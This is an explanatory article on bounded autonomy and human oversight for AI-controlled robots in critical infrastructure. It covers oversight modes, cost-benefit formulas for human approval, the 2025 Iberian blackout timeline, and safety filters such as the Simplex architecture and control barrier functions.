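# Bounded autonomy and human oversight for AI-controlled robots in critical infrastructure

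## Robots in critical infrastructure and what bounded autonomy means

Robots inspect power lines, pipelines and offshore wind farms, carry medicines through hospitals, and crawl through pipes and tunnels that are dangerous for people. Learned AI models now control some of these machines, and their owners must decide how much a machine may do before it asks a person. One approach is bounded autonomy, in which people set the limits and the machine acts freely within them.

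### Critical infrastructure and embodied AI

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), on the resilience of critical entities, defines critical infrastructure as any facility, equipment, network or other asset, or part of one, that an operator needs to provide an essential service. An essential service is one that is crucial to vital functions of society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The annex lists eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and the production, processing and distribution of food.

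The test is based on the service and has no size threshold, so a small water company can qualify, as the law firm DLA Piper points out in *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026). Under the same wording, a robot could itself become critical infrastructure once a service cannot run without it. EU governments had until 17 July 2026 to name the operators concerned. Most of those operators must meet the Directive's duties ten months after they are notified, including reporting a significant disruption within 24 hours of learning of it.

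Robots are common in some of the eleven sectors and rare in others. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) found that robots do little in banking, finance and public administration beyond guarding buildings. In other sectors, drones and unmanned boats inspect transmission towers and undersea cables for faults, delivery robots work in hospitals, and farm robots spray, weed and harvest.

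Some of these robots are also embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines embodied AI by a closed loop. Cameras and other sensors observe the scene, a learned model chooses an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors then observe the scene as changed by the movement. This definition excludes a welding arm that repeats a stored path and an underwater vehicle that a pilot steers by joystick.

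### Two kinds of control software in one robot

Two kinds of software usually control such a robot. One is a conventional controller, a short calculation that engineers write by hand and the robot repeats hundreds or thousands of times a second. It compares a joint's position with its target and adjusts the motor to reduce the difference. It has no representation of the scene or the purpose of the movement.

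A vision-language-action model is a learned model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three components that modern versions share: an encoder that converts images into numerical features, a language model that combines those features with the instruction, and a decoder that produces movement commands. The model is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$, which gives the probability of each action $a_t$ at time $t$, given everything the robot has observed so far ($o_{\le t}$) and the instruction ($l$). Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the actions in recorded human demonstrations as probable as possible, so nobody writes rules for particular movements. One large public collection holds about a million such demonstrations, from 22 kinds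 of robot.

These models are large, and they are slow by the standards of motor control. Many therefore predict a short sequence of actions at once, which the robot carries out before the model processes another image. Li and colleagues call this interval a blind spot.

Minelli, Langella and colleagues (2026), in *From Tabletop to Walking Bot*, built a system of this kind on a four-legged robot carrying an arm. Their model produces plans of ten steps, each lasting 200 milliseconds. Each step has eleven numbers: three for walking and turning speed, one for the tilt of the body, six for the joints of the arm and one for the gripper. Separate software turns those numbers into leg and arm movements. They settled on two-second plans by trial and error. One-second plans made the motion jerky because a new plan replaced the old one before the movement had settled, while three-second plans carried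 on with commands that no longer matched the camera's view. Between predictions, a simple routine running 50 times a second holds the body's tilt and sets the walking speed to zero.

Other systems show the same gap in speed. In the first version of Helix, which the company Figure developed for its humanoid robots, a model with 7 billion parameters ran 7 to 9 times a second while a much smaller model issued movement commands 200 times a second, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* also pairs a planning model with one that produces motor commands. A slow planner can leave a robot idle. The two-armed robot in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) spent 71% of its running time waiting because each plan took longer to generate than to carry out.

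The split between fast hand-written code and slow learned models is already breaking down. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes an added balance layer that runs 1,000 times a second, in which a neural network replaces 109,504 lines of code. Engineers cannot read a network line by line as they could read that code. Speed matters at least as much for human oversight, because a controller that issues 200 commands a second leaves five milliseconds for each, and no person can approve commands at that rate. People can instead approve a task, a plan or a set of limits.

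### What is new compared with older automation

Factories and power stations have run automatic machinery for decades, and the safety engineering around it is mature. Feng and colleagues describe its oldest form, functional safety, which standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 10218 codify. Engineers identify a machine's possible hazards and set the reliability required of each protective function. The method suits a robot that repeats known movements in a known place, preferably fenced off.

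An operator can now tell a robot what to do in ordinary words. Figure's *Helix* presents this as the main attraction, since a skill that once took hundreds of demonstrations might now take one sentence. That is the manufacturer's account, and research prototypes can be much more limited. Minelli and colleagues, for example, drew their instructions from templates for moving a plastic cube. Even so, when operators can word instructions freely, engineers cannot know in advance what the robot will be asked to do.

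Robots are also moving out of fenced work areas. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported from a summit in Singapore that autonomous machines are entering warehouses, delivery networks and public spaces. A strategy officer at the Chinese robot company Galbot expected them to be deployed first at semi-structured industrial sites, where conditions are easier to control. A substation or a pumping station is roughly that kind of site. A gate keeps the public out, but maintenance crews come and go, and ice or fog can change conditions overnight.

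Behaviour is the hardest of these changes to deal with, because nobody can list it in advance. A vision-language-action model returns some movement for every combination of image and sentence, including untried ones, so testing only samples what the robot will do. Minelli and colleagues found that their robot did not reliably turn to look for the cube once it had left the camera's view. Sharma and Pursiainen expect that in truly novel conditions a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. At the Singapore summit, the technology chief of Grab, a company piloting delivery robots there, spoke of "a long tail of issues that could emerge". Good early results may not last either. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from national cyber agencies, lists among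 the risks of AI in plant control systems that models of the process drift over time.

### Why a wrong movement differs from a wrong sentence

A chatbot's mistake usually has to pass through a reader, who may notice it, before it does any damage, whereas a robot's mistake can do damage directly. Li and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that disregards a safety zone, where no content filter can undo the movement afterwards. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), describes the same contrast among software agents. A team can reverse a coding agent's change to a source-code repository, but not a control command that an agent has sent to a chemical process.

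Physical errors also take effect at once. Feng and colleagues observe that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anyone corrects it, as when a loaded arm keeps swinging after the motor stops. Safety checks take time, and Li and colleagues point out that a correct intervention can come too late to help. A filter that checks only the wording of an instruction may miss the danger. For example, "Move the ladder to the wall" sounds harmless but is dangerous if a live conductor hangs in between.

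A disruption that begins with one infrastructure operator can cascade into other sectors and countries, which the European Union gave as a reason for the 2022 Directive. Sharma and Pursiainen single out electricity and communications as the hubs through which failures escalate. A robot that trips one breaker may stop pumps and traffic signals that its designers never thought about.

Robots and text-based AI systems differ in risk by degree, and the risk depends more on the particular action than on the type of machine. A software agent can permanently delete records, while a robot that only takes photographs does little direct harm, although a misread photograph may send an engineer to the wrong repair.

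### Bounded autonomy, and three things it is not

Under bounded autonomy, a robot can act without asking, but only within limits that people set and the system cannot change. Operators can therefore limit a robot even if they cannot list everything it might do. For example, a drone inspecting a transmission line might choose its own route and camera angles while separate software keeps it at least ten metres from the conductors. If the drone's AI model could change that distance, the limit would be only a default setting. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the oversight measures that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems similarly include, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

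A tightly bounded robot can still be highly capable. Zheng and colleagues rate capability and permission on separate scales. They rated one of their company's own data-engineering agents as highly capable and deliberately gave it a lower level of permission. Conversely, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a program with narrow abilities and high autonomy: it can only call a calculator, yet it runs all day without supervision. A better model is therefore not in itself a reason to widen a robot's limits.

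Under remote control a person chooses each movement, whereas under bounded autonomy the machine chooses within limits that people set beforehand. The visible difference can be small. To collect training examples for the four-legged robot, an operator drove it by sending the same eleven numbers that the model later produced, and the software underneath stayed the same.

A robot's autonomy is bounded only if the robot has firm limits, whether or not a person is watching it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) distinguishes effective oversight, which tangibly improves outcomes, from a merely symbolic human role. Among the wrong assumptions it lists are that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, and that operators have the authority to decide. Under the AI Act provision set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what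 the system can and cannot do, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and decide in a given situation to disregard it.

### The four oversight modes

People can take part in a bounded system to different degrees, and Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes.

| Mode | Definition | Example in infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The machine decides and acts with no routine human part, inside preset limits. | A smart grid balances load within milliseconds, faster than a person could react. |
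| Human-on-the-loop | The machine acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or take over. | A drone photographs transmission towers while a supervisor follows on a screen. |
| Human-in-the-loop | The machine cannot carry out a given action until a person approves it. | After an outage, a robot waits for an engineer's approval before it reconnects a line. |
| Human-in-command | People set the goals, limits and escalation rules, and decide when to use the machine at all. | In a regional blackout, crisis managers decide which districts come first and whether robots go out. |

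The two middle modes differ in what happens if the supervisor does nothing. The action goes ahead under on-the-loop supervision but not under in-the-loop supervision.

The names have not always had these meanings. The European Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019 that used three of them, and *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the definitions. There, human-in-the-loop meant the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which the guidelines called "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. For example, no one could intervene in every cycle of a system that runs 200 cycles a second. In the newer usage, a person approves particular actions, so one robot can work in several modes on the same shift, depending on what it is about to do. Human-in-command applies in some form in every mode, because someone has to set the limits.

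### Autonomy, speed and accountability

Suppose a wheeled robot at a waterworks finds a burst joint spraying towards an electrical cabinet. It could close a valve within seconds, but the same valve feeds a hospital. If the robot acts alone, it responds fast enough to save the cabinet. But if the hospital then loses water, no individual made the decision, and MLex describes how responsibility for such systems is already split among AI developers, robot manufacturers and infrastructure operators. If the robot waits for the duty engineer, a named person is accountable for the choice, but the water may reach the cabinet before the engineer answers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states the general trade-off that more autonomy is possible only with less frequent or weaker oversight.

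A manager could have written a rule in advance that lets the robot close any valve except those serving a hospital. For most leaks, this restores the robot's speed, and the manager is accountable for the rule. Zheng and colleagues note that errors under such an arrangement come more often from the design than from the execution. At this leak, the rule keeps the hospital supplied but stops the robot from closing the valve, so the cabinet floods.

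## Which decisions a machine may take alone

Under the manager's rule at the waterworks, the robot controlled most of the valves and a person controlled the hospital's valve. Researchers studying such divisions first asked how much of a job to hand to a computer, and later asked which parts.

### From one scale to four

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed machines that people operate remotely under water. No robot of the time could do such work by itself, and a breakdown at sea was expensive. They therefore advised adding modest computer help to remote control, while people kept the planning and the higher-level decisions. They also set out a scale of ten levels, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

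| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The person decides and acts. |
| 2 | Lists all the options. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few. |
| 4 | Suggests one option. |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves. |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts. |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked. |
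| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to. |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the person. |

Level 5 corresponds to human-in-the-loop. Level 6 is a strict form of human-on-the-loop with a countdown. From level 7 up, the person learns of an action only afterwards, if at all.

A single autonomy rating describes most robots badly, because a robot may do some tasks alone and others not at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rated four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Suppose a substation robot finds an overheated joint but has no tool that could touch it. It might choose its own route and aim its own thermal camera (high on acquiring information), compare the joint's temperature with last month's reading (high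 on analysis), suggest a repair to an engineer (low on decision) and do nothing further (lowest on action).

A protection relay opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a set value. It measures, compares, decides and acts with no person involved, so all four functions are fully automatic. It therefore has far more authority than the robot, even though its analysis, a single comparison, is far less intelligent.

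Parasuraman and colleagues choose a level of automation for each function by looking first at how it affects the person's own performance, including workload, awareness of the situation, over-trust and loss of skill. They then consider reliability and how serious a bad outcome would be. Human performance comes first because automation changes people's work and does not simply replace it. For example, a guard who used to walk the site and now reads a robot's alarms has a different job and can make different mistakes.

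The model is more useful as a vocabulary than for making predictions. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They describe the result as "a frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and real-life observation.

Vision-language-action models turn images directly into movements, so they have no separate step at which a person could make the decision, a problem that did not exist in 2000. An operator who wants to automate perception but leave decisions to people has to add that step, for example by having a planning program propose a task in words before the movement model starts.

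### The argument for a hybrid arrangement

The four functions show where a person can come in, but not whether one should. Sharma and Pursiainen give a general answer for infrastructure, and their argument has four steps:

1. Engineers design AI systems for uncertainty that resembles the data they were trained on.
2. Infrastructure crises go beyond that data. Small faults spread through connected networks, and some risks are ones that nobody has imagined.
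3. People keep an advantage in reading context, weighing values and seeing a problem in a new way.
4. The machine's autonomy should therefore be bounded, inside a hybrid arrangement that gives different functions different modes of oversight.

The six-page paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its steps depend on evidence from elsewhere, which is stronger for some steps than for others.

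The claim that AI copes only with familiar uncertainty fits the trained robots described so far, such as the four-legged one that lost track of a cube outside its camera's view. But it is hard to tell which conditions count as familiar. Nobody can say in advance whether fog on a wet insulator will be close enough to the training images, and a model trained on more varied data will cope with more conditions. The claim also applies only to the learned parts of a system. A relay with a fixed threshold has no training data, although its threshold may still be wrong for the circumstances.

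A recent blackout partly supports Sharma and Pursiainen's claim that crises go beyond past data. On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within a minute and a half, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, describes it as the first of its kind because rising voltage, rather than the usual shortage of power, drove power stations off the grid one after another. However, the investigators found root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American power research institute EPRI, adds that Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before. A system trained on those earlier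 episodes might well have recognised dangerous conditions that morning without being able to predict the collapse.

Sharma and Pursiainen say that surprise is a structural feature of crises and that better technology will not remove it. If they are right, crises will surprise people too, so the argument for human oversight depends on people coping with surprise better than machines do.

The evidence on this point is mixed. Sharma and Pursiainen concede that under stress people misjudge more, attend to less and tolerate less complexity, and that a stream of machine alerts can overload them further. The blackout adds a problem they do not discuss, which is that human experience goes out of date. EPRI notes that grid operators built their instincts over years of running systems dominated by large rotating generators. Grids full of solar and wind plants, connected through power electronics, behave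 differently and give fewer early signs of trouble, so the operators faced conditions their experience had not covered. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities that own power plants on the affected grid, paid for EPRI's review, so its criticism of the grid operator calls for some caution. But its observation about experience applies to control rooms in many countries.

The case for having people decide is stronger when the question is one of values, such as which district should get its power back first. Better forecasts don't give a model the right to settle that question. But people also need the authority to act on what they know. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, Spanish operators said the south was short of generators able to control voltage, and that the market's order of dispatch, which ranks plants by price, was an obstacle to bringing in more. They understood the context, but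 it is unclear whether they believed they were allowed to override the market.

The conclusion that autonomy should be bounded still holds, but it leaves open where the bounds should be. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where people are physically too slow, provided that tested safeguards are in place. They say that neither AI nor human judgement is sufficient alone in a crisis that is both new and fast.

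### Which mode for which sector

To choose among the four oversight modes, Sharma and Pursiainen list seven criteria: the complexity of the task, the level of risk, the consequences of an error, legal and ethical requirements, the response time needed, the mental load on people, and the respective strengths of people and machines. They give no weights. Applied to robots, their criteria give this mapping:

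| Sector | Typical robots | Routine work | Serious decisions and crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Drones, unmanned boats and mobile robots inspecting towers, pipelines and wind farms | On-the-loop or in-the-loop | In-command for large outages |
| Transport | Self-driving vehicles, drones, autonomous ships | On-the-loop | In-the-loop or in-command in emergencies |
| Water, waste water and digital infrastructure | Crawlers, drones and underwater vehicles inspecting pipes, dams and cables | On-the-loop | In-the-loop where an intervention affects safety or service |
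| Health | Delivery robots, monitoring systems, surgical robots | In-the-loop | In-command for strategic and ethically sensitive choices |
| Food and farming | Spraying, weeding and harvesting robots | On-the-loop | In-the-loop where a failure may affect safety, the environment or supply |
| Space and other harsh places | Orbital, planetary and undersea robots | Out-of-the-loop or on-the-loop | In-command for mission choices |

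The pattern is sensible. Human monitoring is enough for inspection, approval is required where the robot would change something, and space robots get the most freedom, partly because signals take too long to reach them. But setting defaults by sector is coarse. The health row gives a linen trolley and a surgical robot the same default. In transport, approval may be impossible in emergencies, since a vehicle about to hit a pedestrian cannot wait for a person to respond. Operators therefore have to decide action by action. Two working rules help in any sector, and the second can be quantified.

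### Is there time to ask?

A person can approve an action only if the whole human response is faster than the harm:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until the harm becomes irreversible, and the left-hand side is the time needed to notice the request, work out what is happening, and give the instruction. If the inequality fails, requiring approval has the same effect as deciding not to act.

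The Iberian blackout is a well-documented case in which the inequality did not hold. ENTSO-E (2025) published a first chronology eleven days after the event, and its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) later filled in the sequence. In the table below, local times marked "about" come from Power Magazine's account of the same investigation, and "trip" means to disconnect automatically.

| Time | Event |
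|---|---|
| About 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and frequency swing across the grid in two episodes. Spanish and French operators damp the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage. |
| About 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 megawatts. |
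| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to trip, with a loss of 928 megawatts. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems begin cutting off customers to save the grid. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses completely. |

In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the grid collapsed completely within 27 seconds of the first large trip. The plants that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that pushes voltage up when there is too much of it, so each loss raised the voltage further and tripped more plants. Even noticing the start would have been difficult, because the voltage on the transmission side was still within Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts. It was 417.9 kilovolts when the Granada transformer tripped, according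 to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the investigators' factual findings.

Shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, could have helped. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. Operators in Spain connect the reactors by hand, and they had no time to connect the rest. They had disconnected some minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down. The investigators recommended automatic control of the reactors. EPRI reports that the French operator already automates about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault, and the grid did not collapse.

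When the inequality fails, asking a person is no longer an option, but someone still has to show that the machine's response is good. Automatic protection drove the Iberian cascade, and some plants disconnected at voltages below the thresholds the rules required, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The automatic cuts to customers worked as designed but did not stop the cascade, because engineers had designed them for falling frequency. EPRI points out that cutting off customers can also raise the voltage.

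Fast action does not require a learned model. A controller that compares the local voltage with a threshold can switch a reactor, and engineers can test it across its whole range. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) draws a similar line for AI that defends grids against hackers. Its "autonomy envelope" lets such a system isolate part of a computer network within milliseconds, but bars it from changing relay settings or operating physical switches without human authorisation. An operator who adopts this rule accepts in advance the damage from any attack that only a physical switch could stop in time, unless a simpler automatic device is ready to act.

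Whether a machine may act alone also depends on how much time the decision allows. On the morning of the blackout, large voltage variations began at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. Grid operators elsewhere typically respond to such signs by starting hydroelectric plants that can control voltage, according to EPRI. A person has ample time to make that decision, but another decision in the same crisis allowed less than a minute. Operators can keep more decisions in human hands by making them earlier or by running the grid further from its limits.

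Many robots can pause, which a grid cannot do. Suppose a drone is ten metres from a conductor and drifting towards it at two metres a second. It will arrive in five seconds, and a supervisor with several screens may need longer than that just to find the right one. If the drone hovers instead, the supervisor can examine the situation properly for as long as the battery lasts. The machine must therefore be free to stop without approval, even where every other movement needs it.

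### Is asking worth the cost?

Having time to ask does not mean that asking is worthwhile. A person who reviews a proposal may miss the error in it, may refuse a proposal that was sound, and always takes some time. Approval pays only if

$$p \times q \times L > D + W$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the machine's proposal is wrong, $q$ is the chance that the person catches a wrong proposal, and $L$ is the loss from carrying one out. $D$ is the loss from the delay, and $W$ is the expected loss from wrong refusals. The inequality comes from comparing two expected losses. Without approval, the operator loses $pL$ per proposal on average. With approval, it loses $p(1-q)L$ from the errors the person misses, plus $D + W$. Approval therefore reduces the expected loss by $pqL - D - W$.

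In an illustrative case, a robot that proposes to operate a switch is wrong 1% of the time, a human reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs 1,000,000 euros. Requiring approval then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 6,000 euros per proposal. Waiting for the reviewer costs 1,500 euros in idle crew and equipment. The reviewer also refuses 2% of sound proposals, at 50,000 euros each, which adds about 1,000 euros per proposal. After these costs, requiring approval saves about 3,500 euros per proposal.

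| Case | $p$ | $q$ | $L$ (euros) | Gain | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer | 1% | 60% | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 2,500 | +3,500 |
| Inattentive reviewer | 1% | 20% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 | −500 |
| More reliable machine | 0.4% | 60% | 1,000,000 | 2,400 | 2,500 | −100 |
| Far costlier error | 1% | 20% | 50,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,500 | +97,500 |

The same arrangement breaks even if the reviewer catches 25% of the errors and loses money if the reviewer catches only 20%. This threshold matters because people miss machine errors for well-known reasons, and they miss a larger share when errors are rare. A more reliable machine can therefore make human approval less worthwhile, both because there are fewer errors to catch and because the reviewer is less likely to catch them.

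When an error would cost 50 million euros, even an inattentive reviewer is worth having, which supports Sharma and Pursiainen's choice of human approval for high-consequence decisions. If a hospital trolley's wrong turn costs 200 euros in spilled linen and lost time, an attentive reviewer saves 1.20 euros per turn, less than the cost of the minute of staff time the review takes. Approval by default therefore makes sense for the surgical robot but not for the trolley.

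The weak point of the formula is its inputs. A site can estimate $p$ from past work, but the estimate holds only for similar conditions, and the true figure in a flood or a fire may be ten times higher. At 10%, the inattentive reviewer saves 20,000 euros per proposal instead of 2,000. The same action may therefore need approval in a storm but not on an ordinary day, unless the storm also makes every minute of delay more expensive. The value of $q$ is also easy to misjudge. It measures how often the reviewer catches the errors that the machine actually makes, and a reviewer who sees only the robot's own camera image will tend to make the same mistakes as the robot. A second camera, or a phone call to someone on the spot, may raise $q$ more than a more conscientious reviewer would.

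Operators should also count the losses that fall on others. If a wrong switching action blacks out a town, its residents bear most of the loss, so an operator that counts only its own repair bill will set $L$ too low and consult a human too rarely.

The formula leaves out accountability. A utility may want a named engineer responsible for every switching action even when the calculation favors letting the machine act alone. With the inattentive reviewer, this costs 500 euros per action. Some will consider that a fair price, although the engineer in this example stops only one error in five and so provides little protection.

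### Robots observe, people decide

Many operators avoid these calculations by letting robots observe but never act. An opinion article in the Observer describes this as a principle that has emerged independently in several countries. Boston Dynamics robot dogs patrol American data centres for anomalies, and staff decide how to respond. Since October 2025, police in Dubai have used a patrol robot that moves through crowds at an entertainment complex and sends 360-degree video to a control centre. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, are testing a robot dog that enters a siege first, while officers make every decision about force.

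There are practical reasons to let a robot watch and report but leave intervention to a person. Sites need more routine watching than guards can efficiently provide, some of it in places where people should not go. What a robot sees can also be ambiguous. In the article's example, a police robot finds a person lying on the pavement at three in the morning. The person may be injured, ill or drunk, and the same scene calls for a different response in each case. A mistaken report usually leads only to a wasted visit, which is far less serious than a mistaken intervention, and a named employee makes the final judgement.

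The article also argues that language models work on text patterns and have no grounded understanding of the physical world. This is a weaker reason, since newer robot models also learn from camera images and recorded movements. The practice has exceptions among the article's own examples. A robot that directs traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhu does more than observe, because drivers act on its signals. The article also presents self-driving cars as a model for how machines can qualify to act, by being shown to have fewer accidents than people over the same distance.

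The larger problem is that observation already shapes the decision. A robot with a high rating for sensing and analysis chooses where to go, which pictures to keep, and what counts as unusual, and these choices settle much of what a person can later decide. Suppose a drone photographs 10,000 insulators, 20 of them cracked, and flags 200 pictures, 16 of which show cracks. An engineer checks all 200 carefully and orders 16 repairs, but never sees the other four cracks. In terms of the approval formula, $q$ is zero for anything the robot does not report, however good the engineer is. Those four insulators stay in place without anyone having decided to leave them there, even though the arrangement was supposed to put a person behind every decision.

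The wording of a robot's report can also influence how people respond. A guard told of a "possible intruder at the east gate" goes out more wary than one told of a "person at the east gate", though both phrases may describe the same image. The wording matters most when time is short, because the guard has less chance to check the video and judge independently.

Control room operators had to make decisions on incomplete information even before robots arrived. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. Within one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, switched in five lines and changed two settings on the direct-current link. EPRI notes that the software that checks a grid for hidden dangers typically refreshes every five to fifteen minutes, so its results can be out of date after so many rapid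 changes. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had. The operators also largely could not see small rooftop solar units, whose disconnections added to the imbalance.

An operator can recover some of the lost judgement by letting the engineer see the original picture next to the label, send the drone back for another angle, and check a random sample of the pictures the drone did not flag. In the insulator example, checking 500 of the 9,800 unflagged pictures would reveal a missed crack only about one time in five. Over fifty similar inspections it would reveal about ten, enough for a rough estimate of how many cracks the drone misses.

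## Physical limits that the AI cannot override

Even a drone that only photographs insulators flies close to live conductors, and it issues too many movement commands per second for a supervisor to approve each one. Engineers therefore put a separate component between the learned model and the motors to test every command against physical limits. This component does not need information about the task, so engineers can keep it small enough to check thoroughly.

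### From proposal to movement

In a robot arm, each control step runs roughly like this:

1. The learned model proposes a command, such as moving the gripper forward at 0.8 metres per second.
2. Sensors measure the arm's position and its distance from nearby hazards.
3. The separate component calculates whether the command would break a limit, either at once or before the arm could slow down.
4. A harmless command passes unchanged. Otherwise the component alters the command as little as it can, or replaces it with one from a backup controller.
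5. The motors carry out the result, and the next step starts from new measurements.

A component that alters or blocks commands in this way is called a safety filter. Engineers use the broader term runtime assurance for any arrangement that checks an untrusted controller during operation.

A safety check can run more often than the model it checks. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter built for a model that returns ten commands at a time. The filter compares each command with the arm's measured position just before the arm carries it out, about 20 times a second. The model takes in no new observations between plans, but the filter keeps using new measurements.

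The limits hold only if the motors accept commands from the filter alone. If a cable left over from testing still connects the model's computer directly to the motors, the model's commands can bypass the filter.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers had to deal with untrusted controllers long before robots ran on learned models. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which let operators test a new controller or update software on dangerous equipment while it kept running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two controls the equipment.

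In a modern version, a learned model might fly a drone along a transmission line while the backup controller can only brake, hover and back away. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup does not have to do the same job as the model. Engineers therefore have to verify only the simple controller and the switching rule.

The monitor must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover. A drone that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 13 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second, but 8 metres to stop from 8 metres per second. If it is flying at the higher speed towards a conductor 5 metres away, switching to the backup comes too late. The states from which a backup controller reliably recovers form its region of attraction, and the learned model may operate only inside the part of that region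 that engineers have certified.

If the certified region is small, the monitor takes control away from the model often and early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and computing the safe region for the current context while the robot runs. The system kept the robot safe under injected faults while a controller trained by imitation did the normal driving.

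A monitor also depends on an accurate model of the machine. The monitor in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) predicts the next state and switches if the prediction is unsafe. If a technician bolts a heavier camera to a drone and nobody updates the model, the drone will brake more slowly than the monitor predicts. A second copy of the same software would make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason for pairing different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

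Switching to a backup can be abrupt, while a filter that corrects commands can make them flicker back and forth near a limit, which engineers call chattering. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built both types of filter for a mobile robot. Both simulate many possible movements over a short period and score each by its smallest safety margin. The switching filter passes the planner's command while the predicted margin stays above a threshold, and otherwise uses the safest movement it has found. The blending filter looks for the command closest to the planner's that does not use up the margin too quickly, which gave smoother motion. Neither has a formal guarantee, because the simulation covers a limited time and a random sample of movements, though in practice the robot could nearly always brake within that time.

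### A control barrier function near a live conductor

A control barrier function gives a stronger guarantee. It is a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The closer the robot comes to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at the limit it may not approach at all. A robot that starts in the safe region then stays there, a property that engineers call forward invariance.

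Take a robot arm working near a live conductor. Electricity can jump across a short air gap, so safety rules set a minimum approach distance. Let $h$ be the distance that remains beyond it, in metres. If the arm moves towards the conductor at speed $v$, then $\dot{h} = -v$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the condition becomes

$$v \le 0.5\,h$$

with speed in metres per second. The filter sends the motors the lower of the model's command and this limit.

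| Distance beyond the minimum ($h$) | Model's command | Limit | Sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.8 m/s towards | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s towards |
| 0.6 m | 0.8 m/s towards | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s towards |
| 0.1 m | 0.8 m/s towards | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m/s towards |
| 0 m | 0.8 m/s towards | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m/s away | 0.05 m/s | 0.5 m/s away |

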